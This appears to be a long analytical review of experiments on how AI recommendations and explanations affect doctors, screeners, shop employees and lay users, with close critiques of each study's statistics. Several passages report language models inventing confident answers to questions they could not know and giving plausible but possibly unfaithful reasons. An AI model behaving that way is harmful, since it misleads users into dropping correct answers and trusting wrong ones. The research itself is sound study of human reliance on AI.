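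When the AI was wrong, the doctors' accuracy barely changed whichever display they saw, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them. But the accuracy of people who are right 11.5% of the time could not fall much. A doctor who switched from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's wrong diagnosis would also count as unaffected, despite following bad advice.

To separate expertise from the difficulty of the task, Xu and colleagues gave 320 medical students the same photographs the doctors had seen. They classed people as "deferential" if they were right only when the AI was, and found more such people among the students than among the doctors. This measure has a similar flaw, because it can class someone who ignored the AI as deferential. A doctor who ignored it and was right 11.5% of the time would have a 78% chance of misdiagnosing both of two cases that the AI got wrong. Differences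 in knowledge, rather than in willingness to defer, may therefore explain some of the gap between students and doctors.

The results on confidence are more favourable to text. Digital Health Insights reports that doctors who read the text had a better sense of when they were right. In the preprint, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with text and 0.08 without AI, and the advantage of text over the other displays held even when the AI was wrong. This could matter because a doctor who knows a diagnosis is uncertain can refer the patient to a dermatologist.

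Comparing the two experiments does not isolate the effect of expertise, because the tasks also differed. Lay people chose between two answers, so guessing would have made them right half the time, while the doctors had to name the disease. *An AI-powered dermatology program led to more confident, accurate diagnoses* (Lutton, 2026) describes a trial that shows how hard naming a disease is. People identifying skin conditions from photographs were right 7.9% of the time with a web search and 22.8% with an AI tool. The two experiments in Xu and colleagues' study also used different classifiers and different instructions for generating GPT-4V's reasons.

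Even so, lead author Orson Xu's explanation is plausible. He told Zewe that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI's reasons against it, whereas lay people use those reasons to form an opinion. If he is right, people can use the AI's reasons to spot a mistake only when they know enough to disagree with them.

### Radiologists and step-by-step reasons

If that is right, reasons should help specialists working in their own field. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases each. Each case came with a short description and one or two scans. A control group worked alone, and the rest received advice from the language model GPT-4 in one of three formats: a brief answer of about 60 words, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses,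 or a step-by-step argument of about 190 words for one diagnosis.

Radiologists who read step-by-step arguments were right 12.2 percentage points more often than the control group and 7.2 points more often than those who read brief answers. Neither the brief answers nor the lists reliably improved accuracy over working alone.

One case concerned a 59-year-old woman who had been blind in one eye for several years and now had a mass in that eye and masses in her liver. The correct diagnosis was a melanoma that had started in the eye. GPT-4's list put a different cancer first and left out melanoma. The step-by-step argument named melanoma of the eye and connected it to the long blindness and the pattern of spread, both of which a radiologist could check in the description. It also included a step headed "Pathological Confirmation", although the description gave no pathology result and mentioned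 only that surgeons had removed the eye to obtain tissue.

Spitzer and colleagues say the improvement came from doctors being better able to judge whether the AI was right. Their figures only partly support this. When the diagnosis and the reasons were both wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step advice 30.4% of the time and the brief answer 30.6%. The step-by-step format looks protective only compared with the list, whose wrong first choice they followed in 80.0% of such cases. They also followed right diagnoses about as often when the step-by-step argument was faulty (94.0%) as when it was sound (90.8%), which is hard to explain if they were checking the argument.

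Some of the benefit probably came from better advice. GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and on 15 when it answered briefly. If doctors follow right advice nine times in ten, one more right case in 20 could add as much as 4.5 points, more than half of the 7.2-point advantage. The step-by-step format was still significantly ahead after a statistical adjustment for whether the advice was correct. But its effect was not significant when the analysis was restricted to cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and reasons were right in every format or wrong in every format. Spitzer and colleagues reply that this restriction also discards the cases where AI support made the most difference.

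The two studies also differ in how GPT-4V produced its reasons, which is unrelated to the doctors. In the dermatology study, it wrote reasons for a diagnosis that another system had already made, so the text could change only how people responded to that diagnosis. In the radiology study, GPT-4V produced the reasons and the diagnosis together, and asking for its reasoning steps may have improved the diagnosis. An improved diagnosis would not show that the reasons were faithful, and Spitzer and colleagues cite evidence that such explanations often do not match how a model reached its decision.

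The two experiments also differ in their comparisons and participants. Even the brief answers in radiology usually contained some justification, so that experiment provides little evidence on whether a reason is better than none. The radiologists had 13.6 years of medical experience on average and were reading the kind of scan they read at work, while the primary care physicians were working outside their specialty.

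Neither study found that longer reasons made doctors follow wrong advice more often than a shorter answer did, except when the reasons came as a list of alternatives. Text did seem to have that effect on lay people. A broader systematic review of medical imaging, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, counts 34 studies that measured the effect of explanations on clinicians' decisions, 23 of which found an improvement. Only six measured safety. Two found a benefit, two found harm, and two found mixed results or no effect.

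### Deciding before seeing the advice

If having a diagnosis in mind protects experts, making everyone commit to one first might help. Xu and colleagues tested this in both their experiments. Half the participants diagnosed each photograph alone, then saw the AI's answer and could revise their own. The other half saw the AI's answer from the start, and the researchers later hid it and asked them to reconsider.

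Whether people saw the AI's answer before or after making their own decision made no detectable difference to final accuracy. The two lay groups finished within half a point of each other, and the two groups of doctors within two points. Xu and colleagues still recommend that clinicians decide first, because the share of deferential people was larger when the AI's answer came first, by 8.4 points among lay participants and 19 points among doctors who read text. Neither increase is statistically significant in the preprint, and a lack of knowledge can be counted as deference on this measure.

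*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, presents the order effect as a weak point in doctors' resistance to bad advice. The preprint's evidence is too thin to support that claim. The two orders also differed in more than timing, since one group gave its final answer with the AI's advice on the screen and the other answered from memory.

Earlier research on diagnostic software favours the opposite order. Spitzer and colleagues cite work in which suggestions significantly improved doctors' accuracy if they arrived before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but hardly helped afterwards. The same tendency may explain both recommendations, since people who have committed themselves to an answer could be harder to move, whether the advice is right or wrong. Deciding first would then reduce overreliance but also lead people to reject more good advice,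 and whether it is worthwhile would depend on how often the AI is right. Zewe describes a compromise in which users give their own hypothesis and the AI then suggests other conditions to consider, instead of giving a longer argument for its own answer.

Committing to an answer first doesn't reliably protect experts either. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering alone, they saw an answer from CORA, a system that looks up medical texts and cites them. They judged whether each cited source supported CORA's answer, regardless of whether they agreed with that answer, and could then change their own.

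Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and spoiled 23 right ones. How they treated CORA's advice depended heavily on its sources:

| | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

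These doctors did weigh the reasons. They almost always rejected a wrong answer when the sources didn't support it, but when a source seemed to fit, they gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases.

The numbers are small, and the doctors themselves judged whether the sources supported an answer; Chanda and colleagues did not assign this at random. A doctor who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read the sources more generously. Hard questions could also have made both the answer and the sources harder to fault.

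Relying on the sources was still sensible. On questions that three doctors rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of the doctors saw support for its answer and 65.8% of the time when they did not. Checking the sources therefore catches many errors, but doctors can still accept a wrong answer that has a plausible source, even when they began with the right one.

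## Two workplace experiments with opposite results: screening innovations and stocking shops

The medical experiments used cases with known diagnoses. At work, people often have to decide before anyone can know the right answer, for example whether a start-up deserves a closer look or how many handbags a shop will sell next week. Two field experiments tested how stated reasons affect such decisions, and their results seem to contradict each other. Screeners at a competition for social entrepreneurs followed a language model's recommendations more often when written reasons came with them, while employees of a fashion company followed an algorithm less often when they could see how it worked.

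### Screening projects at MIT Solve

MIT Solve, part of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, runs yearly competitions for technology projects that tackle social problems. More than 2,200 teams applied in 2024. Before outside judges see the applications, staff reject about half of them by asking five questions in order:

1. Is the application complete, appropriate and intelligible?
2. Does the project have at least a prototype?
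3. Does it address the question that the competition set?
4. Does it depend on technology?
5. Is it good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time?

A project that fails on any question is out. Staff consider the first and last questions subjective and the other three objective.

*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, a 2024 working paper by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, describes an experiment on this stage. The researchers drew 48 projects at random from the 531 entered in a competition on health equity and had GPT-4 assess each one on each question. GPT-4 received examples of past passes and failures, then wrote about 200 words of reasoning and gave a percentage score for how likely the project was to pass. The researchers treated any score below 75% as a failure, so GPT-4 recommended rejecting 28 of the 48.

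The 228 screeners were 20 MIT Solve staff, 52 of its judges and affiliates, 113 business undergraduates, and 43 students and recent graduates from a leadership programme. Each screened 10 to 30 projects, with a countdown of two and a half minutes per project. Each worked under two of three conditions: no recommendation, a black-box recommendation to pass or reject, and the same recommendation with GPT-4's narrative explanation. Because the recommendations were identical, any difference between the two AI conditions comes from the explanation. In the radiology experiment, by contrast, asking GPT-4 for its reasoning also changed its diagnoses. Screeners without recommendations could still open an AI-written summary of each project, so that condition was not entirely free of AI.

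The screeners made 3,002 decisions, which agreed with GPT-4 at these rates:

| | GPT-4 said pass | GPT-4 said reject | All projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation hidden | 78% | 38% | 54% |
| Black-box recommendation | 88% | about 60% | 73% |
| With narrative explanation | 88% | about 65% | 75% |

These rates imply that screeners rejected about 31% of projects on their own, 40% with black-box recommendations and 43% with narratives. Lane and colleagues estimate that the two AI conditions together raised the rejection rate by 9 percentage points. The size of this increase depends on the 75% threshold, which they call somewhat arbitrary. They chose it because the organisers wanted to reject more than half of the entries. With a lower threshold, GPT-4 would have recommended fewer rejections and screeners might have become more lenient, so the experiment does not show that AI advice makes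 people stricter in general.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, a conference paper by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), emphasises that AI advice had most influence when it favoured rejection. Agreement rose by 22 to 27 percentage points for rejections and only 10 for passes. But people already agreed with 78% of the passes, which left little room for an increase. Of the people who would have disagreed with a pass, about 45% followed the advice. For rejections, the figure was about 35% without a narrative and 44% with one. A more telling difference is that adding a narrative raised compliance with rejections but not with passes.

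Narratives increased compliance only when GPT-4 recommended rejecting a project on subjective grounds. Screeners followed those recommendations 12 percentage points more often with a narrative than without one, but followed rejections on objective grounds about equally often either way. This is probably because screeners can check the application for a prototype when told that a project has none, but nothing in the application can refute the claim that a project isn't worth a reviewer's time. However, the researchers did not assign the grounds at random, and the projects that GPT-4 failed on subjective grounds may have been harder to judge in other ways.

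Experts and non-experts responded similarly, unlike the lay people and doctors who diagnosed skin conditions. But "expert" meant someone connected with MIT Solve as an employee, sponsor or reviewer, who may know a lot about competitions without knowing much about health technology. The trade-press article *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) calls the 228 screeners "experienced evaluators", although more than two-thirds of them were students or recent graduates.

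The researchers also recorded mouse movements and clicks for every group except the staff. People who clicked more while considering a rejection on objective grounds were more likely to override it, especially if they had a narrative. A narrative could help an attentive reader find mistakes, because it names particular facts to look up. Alternatively, people who already disagreed may have gone looking for support. Lane and colleagues mention both explanations, which click counts cannot distinguish.

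### From higher compliance to worse decisions

The main outcome in the 2024 working paper was whether a screener passed or rejected a project, not whether the decision was good. Yet a summary on Harvard's website, Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making*, describes narrative explanations as "particularly effective" because people followed them more often. The additional compliance is a benefit only if it was with good advice. A conference version, also titled *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024), was more cautious. It stressed that screeners at every level of expertise could be influenced on subjective questions and needed a new skill in dealing with AI.

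By 2025 Lane and colleagues had replaced "advantage" in the title with "paradox". They reported that people screened better with either kind of AI help than without it, but no better with narratives than with black-box recommendations. They added that narratives might lead people to reject unconventional projects with high potential. Wright quotes the newest version's more negative finding that black-box recommendations improve decisions, "whereas narrative explanations do not, despite inducing higher compliance". It also reports, with little of the earlier hedging, that narratives substantially increased the number of good projects that screeners wrongly rejected.

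A panel of experts determined what counted as "better". Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, says in the ESSEC Knowledge podcast *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox* that experts rated all the projects and that those people passed with AI help tended to have higher ratings. The consultancy Okoone, in its account of the newest version, *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, describes how four experts' verdicts were used to classify each decision as correct, a false positive (passing a project the experts would reject) or a false negative (rejecting one they would pass). Narratives reduced false positives and increased false negatives.

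The conclusion about narratives may have become more negative because the measure changed. If someone rejects many weak projects and a few strong ones, the projects that pass can still have a high average rating, but a count of errors includes every strong project they rejected.

Both measures record agreement with expert opinion. They don't show which projects would have improved anyone's health, and experts, like screeners, can miss an unconventional idea. The claim that narratives filter out transformative innovations therefore goes well beyond the data. The experiment can show only that people given two and a half minutes and a persuasive text sometimes reject projects that a panel of experts rates highly.

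Ayoubi reports that when GPT-4 wrongly recommended rejecting a highly rated project, screeners overrode it about 80% of the time without a narrative and 40% with one. But the agreement rates in the table suggest that this difference comes from only a few projects. Across all of GPT-4's rejections, screeners overrode about 40% without narratives and 35% with them. If narratives halved the overrides of wrong rejections and made no difference to the rest, about one in eight rejections would have to be wrong to produce that five-point gap (0.4 × 0.125 = 0.05), or three or four of the 28 projects.

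About 21 people judged each project in each condition, so there were many individual decisions. But there were so few projects that one or two unusually convincing texts could have produced much of the effect. A loss of this size would lower accuracy across all 48 projects by about three points, which could cancel a modest improvement elsewhere.

If Ayoubi's figures hold for other projects, the practical consequences would be larger than a three-point loss suggests. MIT Solve normally has two people screen each application separately and discuss any disagreement. Assuming they judged independently, each would follow a wrong rejection 20% of the time with black-box recommendations, so both would follow it in 4% of cases. With narratives, those figures would rise to 60% and 36%. When both screeners followed a wrong rejection, there would be no disagreement to prompt a discussion.

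Wrong rejections are also harder to correct than wrong passes, because outside judges read every project that passes but never see the rejected ones. According to Okoone, the researchers accept that narratives could help in work such as fraud detection, where a company may prefer to investigate too many cases than too few. They also suggest showing reasons for and against each project, so the text no longer pushes the reader in one direction.

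### Stocking shops at Tapestry

Tapestry, the American company that owns the handbag brand Coach, employs people to decide how many units of each product to send to each of its shops. Sending too few loses sales, and sending too many leaves stock unsold. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of two algorithms that recommended quantities to these employees. One was interpretable, meaning a person could follow how it arrived at a number, and the other was opaque. The two performed about equally well.

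When employees felt very uncertain about a decision, they accepted recommendations from the opaque algorithm more often than from the one they could understand. They also made better stocking decisions with the opaque algorithm. Earlier research had led DeStefano and colleagues to expect that people would be more willing to use the algorithm they could understand.

To find out why, the researchers conducted 31 interviews with 14 employees. Ten of them made stocking decisions, and the other four were developers and managers. The interviews suggested two explanations.

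The researchers call one of them overconfident troubleshooting. Employees who could follow the interpretable algorithm thought they could spot its mistakes, but they overestimated how well they understood the complex processes involved. Suppose an algorithm recommends sending a shop 12 handbags because it has sold an average of 12 a week over the past three weeks. An employee notices that the calculation ignores a street festival next weekend and sends 20. The employee is right about the omission but also has to guess how many more handbags the festival will sell. If it sells only one more, sending 12 would have been better. If an opaque algorithm had recommended 12, the employee would not have known whether it had already allowed for the festival, and would have had less reason to change the number.

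The other explanation is that employees trusted their colleagues. Including respected peers in the development and testing of an algorithm, which DeStefano and colleagues call social proofing, may make people more willing to accept advice whose reasoning they cannot follow. An uncertain employee can reason that someone with the same experience has tried the algorithm and found that it works. This is evidence that the recommendations are good, even if the employee cannot explain a particular one. The West Point cadets, who deferred more to an adviser described as tested, acted on similar evidence.

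If overconfidence caused the difference, showing people how an algorithm works can hurt their decisions. If colleagues' involvement caused it, the interpretable algorithm might have done as well with the same support. Interviews can suggest such explanations but cannot measure how much each contributed.

The experiment also compared two different algorithms, which can give different advice about particular shops even when their overall performance is similar. If the opaque one more often recommended what employees already had in mind, they would have accepted its advice more often for that reason alone. A better test would give everyone recommendations from the same algorithm and explain to only half of them how it works.

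### A written argument and a rule open to inspection

In the experiments at both MIT Solve and Tapestry, people made better decisions when they could not see reasons for the recommendations, provided that the newest analysis of the MIT Solve data is right. Showing reasons raised compliance at MIT Solve and lowered it at Tapestry, but either change can explain worse decisions. Narratives led MIT Solve's screeners to follow more bad recommendations, while access to the algorithm's workings apparently led Tapestry's employees to reject more good ones.

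The kind of reason given probably accounts for much of this contrast. Each GPT-4 narrative gave reasons for the verdict on a single project. It didn't give screeners a general rule for predicting how GPT-4 would assess a similar project or what would have changed its verdict. Lane and colleagues describe the text as a plausible justification, not a view of the model's inner workings. GPT-4 wrote its reasoning before its score, so the text could affect the score, but it may still be an incomplete or unfaithful account of how GPT-4 reached that score. A screener who finds a mistake in the text therefore cannot tell whether the verdict depended on that mistake.

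An interpretable algorithm shows the actual reason for its recommendation. In the handbag example, an employee can repeat the calculation, apply it to another shop and predict where it will go wrong. The employee can also see what the algorithm leaves out, whereas a fluent written explanation can omit the festival without the reader noticing. People can argue with such a rule, and at Tapestry they seem to have done so too much. Their objections would improve decisions only if they had important information that the algorithm lacked and could judge how much it mattered.

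The results at MIT Solve partly support this account. Narratives increased compliance on subjective questions, where screeners had little to check, but made no detectable difference on objective questions, where screeners could compare the text with the application. A narrative that makes checkable claims may have some of the effect of a rule that people can inspect, even though it does not reveal how the model produced its recommendation.

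Both research teams also appeal to people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand something, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth when it concerns how things work. The team studying MIT Solve suggests that the illusion makes people accept a recommendation because they feel they understand the grounds for it. The team studying Tapestry suggests that a similar overestimate makes people reject one because they feel they understand its flaws. Since this tendency could raise or lower compliance, we can't predict which will happen without also assuming that a persuasive argument leaves people feeling that the verdict makes sense, while a simple rule leaves them feeling that they could improve on it. That assumption is plausible, but neither experiment tested it.

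The people receiving the recommendations also differed. Tapestry's employees were making decisions that were part of their job, whereas most of the MIT Solve screeners were students with 12 minutes of training. Experienced employees might also have argued with a narrative, and hurried students might have accepted a simple rule without looking for omissions. To separate the effect of the type of reason from the effect of who reads it, researchers would have to give the same people both narratives and inspectable rules for the same recommendations.

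### More persuasive text, little change in accuracy

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether more persuasive explanations make people more likely to comply with a recommendation. Of the 320 online participants, half predicted whether people in a US census had earned more than a certain amount, and half predicted whether secondary-school students would pass a course. GPT-4o supplied a prediction for each case, which participants saw alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The predictions were the same in every condition and were right roughly 70% of the time.

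People followed the predictions more often with neutral explanations than with none. The rise with persuasive explanations narrowly missed statistical significance, and compliance seemed to level off or fall when the text was extremely persuasive. Marusich and colleagues suggest that participants found this text unconvincing, perhaps because of its exaggerated language. It also made them slower to decide after they finished reading.

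The explanations had no detectable effect on accuracy. In an exploratory analysis, compliance with wrong predictions rose at least as much as compliance with right ones. But because most predictions were right, equal rises in compliance would have increased accuracy slightly, by an amount that is hard to detect with 80 people in each condition.

The share of participants who did better than GPT-4o was 30% among those who saw only predictions, 31% with neutral text, 23% with persuasive text and 24% with extremely persuasive text. Those differences could be due to chance. The participants had an advantage over the MIT Solve screeners because they learned after every decision whether they had been right. Someone who has just seen a forceful argument for a wrong prediction has good reason to discount the next one.

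### A warning about bias in parole decisions

A stated reason can also warn people about the adviser instead of defending its advice. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 Americans without relevant expertise to grant or deny parole using profiles drawn from altered US criminal records. Participants decided alone, with an AI recommendation, and with both a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed bias against an ethnic group. The researchers simulated the recommendations, making half of them right, and used random numbers to generate the bias shown in the charts.

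The charts hardly changed compliance. Participants agreed with 58.9% of the recommendations without charts and 56.6% with them, a difference that chance could easily produce. Accuracy also barely changed, at 60.2% without AI, 59.4% with recommendations alone and 59.8% with charts added. It was unlikely to rise much, because the recommendations were no more accurate than chance and the random charts didn't show which ones were right.

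Daish and colleagues nevertheless report that the charts made decisions fairer. The gap between each participant's accuracy for Black and white candidates averaged 26.6 percentage points without AI, 16.7 with recommendations and 11.1 with charts. The gap between men and women shrank similarly, although the charts did not mention sex.

A simpler explanation is the number of decisions each participant made, which was eight alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts. Smaller samples produce larger gaps by chance. A participant who treated everyone alike and was right 60% of the time would show an average gap of about 27 points over eight decisions, four for each group. The average gap would be about 19 points over 16 decisions and about 14 over 32.

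Most or all of the apparent improvement could thus come from asking more questions. Daish and colleagues concluded from a simulation before the experiment that the unequal numbers of decisions in each condition would not matter, but the measured gaps closely follow the pattern expected from chance. Equal numbers would have avoided the problem.

The same difficulty may affect their other positive result. The average share of parole denials that were correct rose from 45.3% without AI to 53.5% with recommendations and 62.8% with charts. But 45.3% is surprisingly low for people who were right 60% of the time. Half the candidates went on to reoffend, so anyone who denies parole at least once and is right in more than half of all their decisions must also be right in more than half of their denials. The average may be low because the calculation gave a score of zero to participants who denied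 nobody parole, and participants are more likely to deny nobody over eight decisions than over 32.

### Learning from results

People can also judge an adviser by its record, without hearing any reasons. *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* compares how explanations and track record affect trust in an interactive prediction task. Some participants received information that made the AI model more interpretable, and some received feedback on outcomes. Interpretability did not reliably increase trust. Feedback increased it more strongly and more consistently, but neither had more than a minimal effect on task performance.

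That result fits the suggestion that Tapestry's employees trusted an opaque algorithm because colleagues had tested it. It also shows the limit of such trust, since people can learn from a good record that most recommendations are right, but not which ones will be wrong. To improve on the recommendations, they need other information about the case, such as what an employee knows about a particular shop.

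Feedback is also easier to get for some decisions than for others. Tapestry can compare what it sent to a shop with what the shop sold, although it may never learn how many more handbags customers would have bought if the shelves had been fuller. MIT Solve can follow the projects it supports, but its screeners ordinarily learn much less about the ones they reject. If a persuasive narrative leads them to turn down a good project, they are unlikely to discover the mistake.

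## People who do not check: chatbot users and loan officers

The screeners at MIT Solve saw GPT-4's narratives whether they wanted to or not. People who use a chatbot or a scoring program can usually ignore the advice, look for the answer elsewhere, ask for the reason behind a score or admit that they don't know. In several recent experiments, many did none of these things, even when the advice was wrong.

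### Film questions that a chatbot got wrong

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone answered the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants typed their answers and could always write "I don't know" or leave the box empty.

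Some participants could also consult an AI tool. The researchers used Step 3.5 Flash, a language model from StepFun, but did not tell participants its name. They chose details that people rarely describe online so that the model would tend to invent an answer, and it nearly always did. In the first experiment, participants queried the model live, and about one request in ten failed. In the later experiments, the researchers avoided this by storing three answers to each question and showing one at random.

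Access to AI almost eliminated "I don't know" answers. In the second experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, compared with 3% for those who could consult it. Across the three experiments that also scored accuracy, unpaid participants got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% with it. In the only experiment that measured confidence, unpaid participants without AI gave an average rating of 30 out of 100, close to the 28% of questions they got right, while those with AI gave an average rating of 76 but got 10% right.

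People who used the AI lost two-thirds of their right answers, so they were not using it only to fill gaps in their knowledge. Filling gaps would have replaced "I don't know" with wrong answers but kept the right ones. Their scores are close to what they would have got by copying the AI's answers. One of the 18 stored answers was acceptable under the researchers' answer key (that the turtle in the film *Momo* is green). Another described white shirts with blue trim, but only "white" counted as right. Copying would therefore have scored about 6%, or 11% for people who shortened the second answer to "white".

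### Payment and unrequested advice

In the last three experiments, half the participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and neither gained nor lost for "I don't know". They were told this rule once in the third experiment and at every question in the fourth and fifth. The fifth experiment also automatically displayed an AI answer beside each question.

| Experiment | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
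|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Payment made people with AI slightly more willing to say "I don't know", but only when the researchers kept reminding them of the payment. It raised accuracy more consistently, by five to seven percentage points in each experiment. Paid participants also requested the AI's answer less often. In the fourth experiment, for example, they requested it on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for unpaid participants. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would encourage "I don't know" less when AI was available, but none of the three experiments showed this.

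Even so, the paid participants did worse on average under their payment rule than if they had answered "I don't know" to all six questions, which would have lost them nothing. The percentages in the table imply that those with AI lost an average of 36 to 39 cents over the six questions, while those without it lost 3 to 7 cents.

Showing people the answer unasked had much the same effect as letting them request it. "I don't know" responses therefore also disappear among people who do not seek advice, which matters for search engines that put an AI summary above their results.

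### An adviser chosen for its mistakes

None of this shows how often AI is wrong, because the researchers picked questions that their model would get wrong. In July 2026 they put the same questions to three better-known models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three failed the question about which vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy, but they often got the others right.

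The participants did not know that the advice was wrong. Nobody told them how accurate the tool was, and they got no feedback from which to find out. The fall in "I don't know" answers could therefore still have been sensible delegation to a tool they thought reliable, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it cannot have been, because the advice was wrong. With equal gains and losses, it makes sense to answer whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong. Someone used to a chatbot that gets three in four film questions right would have good reason to answer, with about 75% confidence, which is roughly what the participants reported.

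The experiments show that people had no effective defence against an adviser that was much worse than they expected. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether people would stop saying "I don't know" as readily with an AI that is usually right, though doing so would be less harmful in that case.

### Reasoning puzzles with an optional chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested people with a chatbot that was wrong about half the time. They used seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer tends to come to mind first. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

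In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o in a chat window. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give, at random, either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. Participants opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they gave the chatbot's answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender" and consider it a broader form of dependence than automation bias.

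The 79.8% figure covers only the puzzles on which people chose to open the chat. People who trusted AI more opened it more often, and those who had already solved a puzzle had little reason to ask. The rate might be lower among people shown a wrong answer they hadn't asked for. Across all the puzzles for which the chatbot was set to give a wrong answer, including those on which the chat was never opened, the figure is about 42%.

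The choice of wrong answers for the chatbot also inflates the rate. Participants who worked alone got only 45.8% of the puzzles right, and many of their mistakes were presumably the same tempting answers that the chatbot gave. Someone who already thinks the ball costs 10 cents and then reads "10 cents" from the chatbot counts as having followed it.

Shaw and Nave assigned chatbot access at random, so comparing everyone who had access with everyone who did not avoids both problems. Accuracy with access was 71.0% on puzzles where the chatbot was right and 31.5% where it was wrong. The second figure is 14.3 percentage points below the accuracy of people working alone. If access affected only people who opened the chat, which happened on 52.8% of the puzzles where the chatbot was wrong, it turned about 27 right answers into wrong ones per 100 consultations (14.3 / 0.528). In most of the 80 consultations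 per 100 in which people gave the chatbot's wrong answer, they would probably have been wrong without it.

By the same calculation, when the chatbot was right, it added about 46 right answers per 100 consultations. Participants with access therefore got about 51% of the puzzles right overall, five points more than those without it, although the chatbot was no more reliable than a coin toss. They were also more confident (77% against 65%), and their confidence did not reliably fall when the chatbot gave them more wrong answers.

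"Surrender" describes a state of mind, which can't be inferred from how often people follow the chatbot. Shaw and Nave count every wrong answer that matches the chatbot's as surrender, even when the person thought hard about the puzzle and made the same mistake. The chatbot always explained its answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have followed them as often without explanations.

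In a second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. They opened the chat about as often as people without a time limit (50% vs. 54% of the time) and followed wrong answers at a similar rate (72% vs. 75%). The limit may have made it harder to consult the chatbot as well as to think, since reading and typing in a chat window take time.

In a third experiment, some participants got 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had been right. They overrode 42% of the wrong answers they looked up, compared with 20% for the other participants, and followed right answers slightly more often. In the film experiments, payment alone produced smaller gains. Feedback may explain the difference, since it showed participants that the chatbot made mistakes, but Shaw and Nave always combined feedback with payment, so they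 can't separate the two effects.

### Mazes and the cost of checking

People may not check advice because they are lazy, or because they sensibly save effort by checking only when the likely benefit is worth the trouble. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested the second idea in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, using five experiments with 731 people in total.

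Participants had to say which of a maze's four possible exits could be reached from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, and whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall. Anyone who followed the route could find the mistake without solving the maze.

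The researchers used small, medium and large mazes, with grids of 10, 25 and 50 squares a side. The highlighted route reduced overreliance in the large mazes, but not detectably in the small and medium ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues explain that solving a small maze takes about as little effort as checking a route through it, whereas in a large maze checking a route is much easier than finding one.

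Another experiment gave participants the same information in a form that was harder to use. They read the route as a list of directions ("left, up, right") instead of seeing it highlighted, and had to match each word to a step in the maze. Overreliance was higher with these lists than with the highlighted route in both medium and large mazes, and no lower than with the suggestion alone.

The researchers also tried making mistakes more obvious by colouring the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion in a large maze.

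People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus for a right answer was higher. In another experiment, 114 people each solved some large mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per right answer and others for 50 cents. A rough calculation shows why a good reason and a good bonus work together. The AI is wrong one time in five, so a check that catches every mistake is worth 10 cents per maze at the higher bonus and a fifth of a cent at the lower one. Ignoring the AI and solving the maze alone would add less than 2 cents per maze even at the higher bonus, since people working alone in pilot tests were right 83.5% of the time, averaged over all maze sizes.

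The last experiment measured how much pay participants would give up for an explanation. They chose repeatedly between a fixed payment for doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion and a smaller payment for doing one with an explanation as well. They gave up more for a highlighted route in medium mazes than in small ones, and more for a highlighted route than for a list of directions.

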